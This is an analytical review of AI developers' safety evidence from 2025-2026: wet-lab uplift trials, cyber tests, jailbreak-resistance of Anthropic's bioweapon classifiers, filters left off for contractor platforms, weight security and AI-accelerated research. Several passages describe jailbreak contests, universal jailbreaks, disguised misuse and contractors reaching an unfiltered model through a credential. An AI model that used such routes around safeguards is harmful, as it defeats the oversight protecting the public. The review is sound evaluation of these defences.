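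Over eight weeks the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its published genetic sequence. They had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA (*molecular cloning*) and produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

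Only 4 of 77 people with AI models (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. People with models did better on four of the five tasks in the trial, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants. The largest was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

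The result is evidence against a very large effect. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual results were far from those figures. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, likewise expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect".

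The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the models' users had succeeded than of the other group. With more than eight weeks, someone might have turned that progress into a finished virus. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attempt would face obstacles that the participants did not.

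Whether an effect of up to 2.6 times would be acceptable depends on how uplift translates into risk, which no laboratory trial can measure. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Their estimate is opinion, but it explicitly links a trial result to a level of danger, which the 2025 reports did not do.

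Many participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences and materials from the models, which helps explain why high test scores had not led to success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. One popular interpretation was that *tacit knowledge*, the kind people acquire by doing, would keep beginners from succeeding however good the models became.

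Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a good reason to doubt that hands-on skill was the main obstacle. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reanalyzed the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 before joining them in the lab. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but only 12 of them produced the right result, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so bad choices at the computer stage accounted for many of the failures.

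Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose badly might also have failed in the lab. They may also have been less skilled to begin with. More importantly, newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made, and they handle poorly written questions better. The trial is therefore decent evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about late-2026 models.

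Newer models still make mistakes in harder cloning work. The test *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) gives detailed results for 12 tasks, with five attempts per model at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 32 of its 60 attempts, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 23 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 13. Common errors included faults in designing *primers* (short pieces of DNA used to copy longer ones), which a molecular biologist would normally foresee but a beginner might not. Results varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra failed all five attempts at one task on which Gemini 4 Argon succeeded every time, and the reverse happened on another. One or two tasks are therefore too few to rule out a danger. Because every model gets the same tasks, the results can also be compared across developers, unlike those in separate company reports that each use their own version of a test.

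Computer-based trials have found larger effects than the laboratory one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI models did better than beginners with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, notes that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so beginners with AI models still got most of the answers wrong. Together, the computer-based and laboratory results suggest that a developer that measures uplift only with computer-based tests is likely to overstate the practical danger, so a low result on these tests is stronger evidence of safety than a high result is of danger.

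Time is a bigger obstacle to more laboratory trials than money. Hong and colleagues' trial took four people more than a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the participants had finished. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR (2026) estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench, a larger collection of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A developer can't run a trial like that on every model before release, but it could run one periodically and use the result as evidence about its newer models.

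### Anthropic's biology evidence in 2026

Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it can help with known biological and chemical weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to make new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The claim that the model lacks dangerous skills therefore covers only new weapons, as it did for Opus 4.6 in February.

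CB-2 is harder to test with questions because it concerns weapons that do not exist, so nobody has an answer key. Anthropic relies heavily on experts who use the model and experts who grade the results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Participants worked on scenarios about rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

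But no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated how original small variations were, and misjudged which technical details mattered. These failures are the best evidence that the model lacks dangerous skills, because helping someone plan a weapon faster is of limited use if the plan won't work.

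The time savings are weaker evidence in either direction because they come from graders' estimates and participants' impressions, with no comparison group working without the model. Such impressions can be unreliable. During Hong and colleagues' trial, people who had AI models came to think less of the models' help, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have been useful. Opus 5.5 also belongs to a less powerful class of model than Mythos 5.2, so the rise from 8.4 to 15 days partly reflects a difference in size. The rise is still large enough that readers need to know what figure Anthropic would consider too high.

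Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but doubted that its method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. He also asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", which Anthropic had not specified. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in 2025, and in one respect Anthropic has moved further from fixing it. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's February 2026 safety framework puts less emphasis on results that rule a danger in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic has also since updated its definition of the threshold for novel weapons.

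Anthropic gives a partial answer in words. It wrote that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered "disqualifying for CB-2" in Mythos 5.1. A reader can infer that a model without those weaknesses might reach the threshold, and can check whether the next report still describes them. This is more useful than only saying that a model fell short, but it would be more useful if Anthropic specified in advance how many of the weaknesses would have to disappear and who would decide that they had.

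Anthropic has made some progress on elicitation. For a task that involved modelling and designing RNA sequences, it disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had one million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), two hours of tool use and a specialised processor, while human participants had two to three hours. Critics objected that this was too little for the model, because a million tokens cost about $50 and they estimated that the humans had received two to ten times the resources. They wanted to see whether the model's score rose with a bigger budget. Readers of the 2025 reports could rarely make such a specific objection, because they did not have the figures.

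The small number of experts remains a weak point. The judgement on Mythos 5.1 may have rested on fewer than ten, and only three assessed how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The critics still agreed, from the public evidence, that the model probably fell short of CB-2. But with so few graders, one unusually strict or generous person could noticeably change the result, and this problem will get worse as models approach the threshold.

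### Cyber skills

Models now score too high on many cybersecurity tests for those tests to rule out dangerous skills. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all 35 challenges in a set from Cybench, a well-known capture-the-flag collection, and Anthropic acknowledged that it needed much harder tests. The model also completed simulated attacks on private networks from start to finish, which would take an expert more than ten hours.

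Anthropic has since moved to tests that are closer to real attacks. In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it named tests based on real software, including the Firefox browser, and said the models had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released. In a report about three weeks later, it said that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test included. Anthropic's reporting is candid and informative about their abilities, and the results make it hard to claim that the models lack dangerous cyber skills in general.

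On the most advanced work, Anthropic wrote of Opus 5.5 that it saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". This is weaker than evidence that the model can't. Its strength depends on how hard the testers looked and what they would have accepted as an indication, because there is no known answer against which to check a new method of attack or a new biological weapon. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page is direct about the dangers that its tests do measure. It describes the model as "highly capable for cybersecurity and biology research", and the company limits access to organisations that it has vetted.

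## How well do reports show that safeguards work?

Developers have published some good evidence that their filters are hard to trick, but much less evidence that the filters are always running or that a thief couldn't take the model and run it without them. Anthropic has disclosed more about this than its main competitors, including that its biological-weapons filters did not run on the conversations of some 50,000 contractors for about eleven months without the company noticing.

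### Four companies change their argument

Between May and August 2025, four leading companies stopped claiming that their strongest models lacked dangerous biology skills. Anthropic was the first, releasing Claude Opus 4 on 22 May under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online. Google DeepMind followed in early August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI later that month in its report on Grok 4. The companies said only that these models might be able to help amateurs make biological weapons, but they now had to defend the claim that their safeguards worked.

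Once a developer stops claiming that its model is unable to give dangerous help, it has to show that determined people will fail to get that help, whichever route they choose. They might find a *jailbreak*, a way of asking that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. They might also obtain a kind of access that the filters don't cover, or steal the model's *weights*, the trained numbers that make it work, and run a copy with no filters at all. Even excellent evidence about jailbreaks is of little use if one of the other routes is open.

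The developer also has to decide how much protection is enough. Anthropic's framework required protections robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this as placing significant obstacles along the most likely routes to a weapon, and acknowledged that others might read the rule more strictly. The report also said that nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence, which is fair, since there are no statistics on weapons made with AI help. But "significant obstacles" has no defined threshold, so readers have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

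### What Anthropic's tests showed

Anthropic's main protection is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones. Slower, more powerful classifiers scan conversations afterwards for signs of a jailbreak. Anthropic also vets customers who need unfiltered access, pays people who report jailbreaks, and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

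The best evidence came from a public contest. Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an early version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, only four got through all eight, each taking at least 33 hours and 50 on average. This is strong evidence that a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a subject, was hard to find. However, the contest did not test the classifiers that Anthropic later deployed in its product, which were smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic pointed this out and said the deployed system might be less robust.

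Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks usually make a model's answers worse. It scored answers by how many of the expected details they contained and compared them with answers from a version of the model that refuses nothing. Averaged over the eight questions, the jailbroken answers scored about 4.8 and the unrestricted ones about 7.0, so people who beat the filters still got roughly 70% as much of the expected detail. Anthropic described the unrestricted scores as "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers did slightly better. Anthropic noted that contestants moved on as soon as they had a passing score. Someone who wanted a weapon would keep asking, so the contest probably exaggerates how much a jailbreak degrades the answers.

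For the version it was about to release, Anthropic relied more on automatic tests. It applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions to produce 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. That is a good result against known methods, though 10,000 variations on 25 questions test much less than 10,000 different questions would. The new classifiers also blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

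Other figures are harder to interpret. The classifiers blocked everything from an internal trial about planning an attack, but only 72% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 65% of another public set of questions about hazardous knowledge. Neither of the lower figures necessarily indicates a failure, because both sets leave out the most dangerous questions, and a filter that blocked every question in them would also stop a lot of ordinary science. But a reader can't tell which unblocked questions Anthropic would have wanted to block.

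A *bug bounty*, a standing reward for reporting weaknesses, lets testing continue after release. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or about $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours to find one. If a bounty programme receives few reports, participants either found little or reported little. A better-funded group might still find weaknesses, and someone with another buyer might not report theirs. Anthropic planned to look for signs that jailbreaks were selling for more on the black market.

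Anthropic also tested how quickly it could repair a weakness. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing into two halves, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took less than an hour and checking it took another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same round of testing, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new real attack would. Anthropic expected some future attack methods to defeat this kind of repair entirely.

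After the repair, the share of harmless material that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Such mistakes drive away legitimate users, so developers are under pressure to reduce them. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it retrained the classifier for its newer model, Claude Fable 5, to block fewer harmless requests. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and requests about subjects such as virology and toxicology still go to a different model, Opus 5. Loosening a classifier that blocks too much is reasonable, but test results from before the change are weak evidence of how well the current one works.

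From this evidence, Anthropic made an unusually specific forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer, which could mean 6 to 12 days of access during a two-month project. Anthropic considered this tolerable because it thought an amateur would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months, and the answers would probably be worse than normal. It acknowledged that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a serious possibility, since someone stuck on a particular problem might need only one conversation. If he is right, a few days of access are much more dangerous than Anthropic assumed, and its emphasis on universal jailbreaks is partly misplaced.

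### Testing with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should test every model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic's comparison with an unrestricted model is a small example of this. Testing without safeguards shows how much an attacker would gain if the protections failed or someone stole the weights, while testing with them shows how well the protections work. If a developer reports only that a protected model gave no dangerous answers, readers can't tell whether the model was unable to answer or its safeguards stopped it. And if a weak model's safeguards have never been properly tested, nobody knows whether they would be good enough for a stronger successor.

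The table shows what Bowen and colleagues found in companies' reports on models from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | What the developer had reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Results with and without safeguards |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Neither yet, only a "medium" risk rating and a promise of a report |
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results without safeguards, from "low-refusal" versions that it did not define |
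| Google Gemini 1.5 | Results with safeguards, with little detail |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | Basic results with safeguards |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | A statement that it had found no meaningful help to attackers, without results |
| DeepSeek R1 | Neither |

For the last three, results without safeguards matter most. Anyone who downloads a model can try to train its refusals away, so a high refusal rate at release is limited evidence of safety.

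Bowen and colleagues also tried the approach on four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but their knowledge scores were lower, at 55% and 45%.

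A knowledge test alone would have made the two OpenAI models look equally dangerous, and a refusal test alone would have made o1 look the same as the two weaker models. But the results don't show that o1 was safe. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily, and a model can resist a plain request for something dangerous much more easily than 50 hours of work by a skilled attacker. They want companies to include that kind of attack when they test models with safeguards on.

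### How the other companies compared

In August 2025, a critic compared the safeguards claims of the four companies that had changed their argument. The critic thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their filters were robust, though neither had made a complete case. The other two had published very little.

Google DeepMind used classifiers but did not report whether they blocked dangerous answers, or how often. xAI said it had installed "filters" against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were. It also reported that, even without the filters, Grok answered none of the harmful test requests by default and 1% when testers used a jailbreak. The critic doubted this because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a well-known chemical weapon. The explanation may be that xAI chose narrow filters that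 worked well on the subjects they covered, but it did not report enough for readers to tell whether the filters were narrow or ineffective.

The 1% figure also depends heavily on which jailbreak the testers used. A filter can stop nearly everything one method produces and fail against another, so the attackers' identity and skill matter as much as the success rate. According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the UK AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, including the bug bounty. This makes the institute's results more valuable and a lack of reports from the bounty less reassuring. Other skilled groups might do even better than the institute.

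The critic was also unsure whether even the companies with good filters kept them on all the time, though the protections seemed adequate when they were on. When the critic wrote this, Anthropic's filters had already been off for one large group of people for about three months.

### The filters that weren't running

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the ratings in training. Anthropic first deployed models with its new bioweapon classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on anything contractors sent through its rating platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the August risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models this way, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations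 with the models.

The cause was a setting meant for the company's internal work, which turned off both the blocking and the records that Anthropic's reviewers would have used to notice a problem. Anthropic had left contractor vetting to outside vendors, many of which could not have screened out even a fairly unskilled person with bad intentions.

None of the tests in Anthropic's 2025 report could have found this failure, though all of their results may still be correct. They measured how often the classifiers stopped attacks that they checked, and in this case the classifiers checked nothing. Anthropic had also described its protections as a series of layers, each meant to catch what the others missed, but that works only if the layers don't all fail for the same reason. Here, one setting had disabled both the filter and much of the system for detecting filter failures. It would have been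 more useful to regularly send a request that should be blocked through every route into the model.

Anthropic had anticipated part of the problem. In a footnote to its 2025 report, it said that a period with the classifiers down would be somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak available, "although worse", and that it expected such periods to be rare. It also planned to keep a list of its deployed models and check that the protections worked consistently across its products, but it apparently did not include the rating platforms in these checks. Anthropic later said that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", an omission that readers could not have known about because Anthropic was unaware of it when it wrote the report.

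After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 look for dangerous biology in everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, according to The Next Web. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the models with dangerous requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 test conversations. They found a few that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

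That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the size of the search suggests. It depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed and on the 378 test conversations, where a malicious contractor would have been hardest to spot because dangerous requests were part of the job. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have been hired. Finding nothing bad in a random sample of 30 is compatible with as many as 35 or so bad conversations among the 378. There is no sign that any existed, but Anthropic could have settled the question by reading the rest.

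Anthropic changed its current assessment and also revised an earlier one. It now rates the biological risk from its models in February 2026 as "low" instead of the "very low" it originally published. It also said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks this is the right lesson. If someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had found a way around them without needing a jailbreak.

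A second failure on the same platforms supports that view. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the biology filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no sign that anyone had taken the weights. In 2025, Anthropic had thought an attacker was unlikely to get in by misusing a trusted customer's access. These contractors were not trusted customers, and nothing suggests they wanted weapons, but they reached an unfiltered model without breaking a filter.

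No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. Competitors may have similar gaps that they haven't found or disclosed, so Anthropic's report doesn't show that its safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic said it had published its gaps partly to encourage competitors to look for their own.

### Anthropic's evidence in 2025 and 2026

The May 2025 report is still the better source on how hard the filters are to beat. It gives the number of attackers, the hours they needed and the quality of the answers they got. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists much the same defences. The August 2026 report mostly repeats earlier material on classifiers, as Mowshowitz notes, even though the models they protect had become far more capable. A filter that took an attacker 50 hours to beat in 2025 may take more or less time now, and the value of getting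 past it has certainly risen.

The August report adds evidence from real use, most of it unflattering. This is an improvement because the gap and the stolen access involved the whole system that people used, whereas the 2025 contest covered an earlier version of one part. Readers of the 2026 report still know less than they should about how strong the filters are today, but they have a much better idea of how the protections fail.

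Anthropic has also published examples of misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). McPhillips reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that five of the cases involve biology. Some involved possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Anthropic caught the users even though they had got around controls that block people in certain regions and had disguised the purpose of their work.

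These cases show that people try to evade the protections and that monitoring catches some of them, but not what share it catches. Five cases could be nearly all the attempts or a small fraction, and an increase next year could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by having testers pose as malicious users and reporting how many of them its monitors caught.

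### Could someone steal the model?

Filters protect only the copy of a model that its developer runs, so a safeguards claim also needs evidence that nobody can steal the weights. Evidence of this security is the weakest part of what developers publish, because they mostly offer assurances that outsiders can rarely check.

RAND has proposed five levels of security for AI model weights, with level 5 needed to protect against the most capable governments. The critic who compared the four companies in 2025 thought their models needed level 3, to keep criminals from stealing the weights and spreading them. The critic believed Google DeepMind's claim to have reached level 2 but considered that level inadequate. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, without saying which attackers it could stop. xAI said its security would keep out a motivated attacker without government backing,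 but it gave no evidence, and the critic found the claim very implausible. Google's claim was the most credible of the three, although it described the least ambitious protection.

Anthropic claimed to be well protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies. One critic thought that this protection, if real, would have been enough for Anthropic's models at the time. But shortly before it had to meet its own standard, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights. This exception matters for attacks by outsiders as well as by dishonest employees, because an outsider who takes over an employee's account may get the same access. It is also unclear how many people the exception covers. One reader of the policy had assumed 50 to 100, and estimated that a broader definition under discussion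 would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic covered theft of model weights in two short paragraphs and referred readers to a companion report for its security measures. It judged that stealing the weights would be very challenging for the vast majority of attackers, and that it would probably notice a thief who shared a copy widely. The second point offers little reassurance about a thief who keeps the copy private. Developers have good reason to publish less about security than about filters, since a detailed description could help an attacker. But they could still report how well a hired team of attackers did and how long it took to notice them, without saying how they got in.

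By August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was still protecting its model weights to the ASL-3 standard, which still did not cover attacks by national governments. In 2025, Anthropic could plausibly say that few governments would try hard to steal Claude Opus 4. That claim is much harder to believe about Model 2, which may be the best model in the world.

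## How do developers judge whether AI is speeding up AI research?

Model 2 could matter a great deal even if nobody steals it and Anthropic never releases it, because Anthropic uses its most capable models to help build their successors. Several developers therefore try to estimate how much AI is speeding up their own research. They used to rely on tests of programming and research skill, but the best models now do so well on these that developers have turned to staff surveys, trends in overall ability and their own judgement. This evidence is imprecise enough that a company and its reviewers can interpret it differently. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its private estimate was just under double, and METR later thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own threshold.

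### Why research has a threshold

METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict AI agents doing AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described three dangers of such acceleration. A government that got ahead in AI could use its lead to gain military power and expand surveillance, models with dangerous aims could do enormous harm through the technology they helped to invent, and very fast progress could create many other dangers at once. Anthropic's best guess was that, of the threats the report covered, automated research was the most likely to transform the world, and that its stakes could be several times those of the others.

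The developer itself is the main user of a model's dangerous ability to speed up AI research, whereas with weapons the main worry is misuse by outsiders. It can use a model this way without ever releasing it. The developer also holds most of the evidence, such as how staff use the models and how quickly each one improves on the last. Outsiders can test a released model's programming skills, but those tests don't show how much faster the developer is working.

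### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" in February. This was an inability claim. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so.

Anthropic's tests no longer gave strong evidence that Opus 4.6 was less capable than an entry-level researcher. The model solved about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. On an internal set about improving machine-learning code, it got the top score or close to it on most tasks. On another, which includes scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored too high for that conclusion.

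Anthropic also tracked the pace of improvement by asking how much more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. It estimated that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but had little confidence in this estimate.

The case therefore depended mainly on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools around it, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage an ambiguous task for a week, didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and was poor at revising its plans when it learned something new. Their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which is a doubling.

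The reasoning is limited but sound, since a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff. Anthropic also deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance jobs, whereas earlier surveys had focused on heavy users. That makes the sample more representative, but some of the difference from earlier surveys may come from the change in respondents.

### METR's objections

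METR concluded in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's rating. Most of its objections concerned the survey.

One serious problem was that the lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it impossible. Sixteen answers of that kind can't support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

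METR also thought 16 responses were too few, though it classed this as a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had said no, about one in six of their colleagues might still have said yes.

Five of the 16 had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it was less likely to catch misunderstandings in the other direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR said an accurate summary would have been that one participant did not answer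 and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was a main input into deciding whether the model needed the next safety level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

A better survey would still have relied on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. In *wunan's shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, wunan doubted Anthropic's productivity figures for the same reason. By its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considered the data from its newer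 trials of programmers' speed unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

METR's broadest objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose what to study, progress could still become much faster and bring the same dangers. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its analysis addressed only the first of these. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields because it assumed AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this was likely but wanted an argument for it.

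METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It also had its own test results, further private information from Anthropic, and the knowledge that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Some of this extra evidence appeared only after the model's release, so it suggests that Anthropic was right but doesn't show that the company had good grounds at the time. Public use also can't provide evidence about a model that the developer keeps to itself.

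METR expected Anthropic to respond with two small corrections to the report. Anthropic would mention the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements to the model's tools. METR withdrew two objections in an updated review because it expected these changes. The corrections made the description of the survey more accurate but did not make the survey better evidence.

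### A new threshold

Anthropic made a bigger change in July 2026, when it defined the threshold as a rate of progress in a new version of its safety framework. Cotra (2026) paraphrases the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic has to observe or expect that its models' overall abilities are improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it has to be plausible that AI's research work is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

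Setting the threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress gives it a number and addresses METR's complaint about partial automation, since progress could double while people remained in charge. But a rate of progress is harder to measure than a test score. Anthropic has to choose a measure of overall ability, decide which earlier period to compare it with, and separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and computing power. The threshold also covers what Anthropic expects, so the company has to make a forecast.

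In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", one step above the "very low" given in February's summary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, nevertheless describes the rating as unchanged but held with less conviction.

By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems. The Next Web reported that the company's clearest tests had saturated. A test of whether models could substitute for researchers had not saturated, and Zvi Mowshowitz gives Model 2's score as 62.8%, compared with 54.8% and 50.3% for two Mythos models.

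Anthropic publicly described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to call this roughly two than less than two.

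The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged growing uncertainty about its autonomous systems. But someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have thought the factor was 1.3 or 1.5. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to the threshold.

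METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. But the warning is less useful if the public hears about it months later.

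### How much faster?

METR published its own estimate on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

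Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main evidence still public is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

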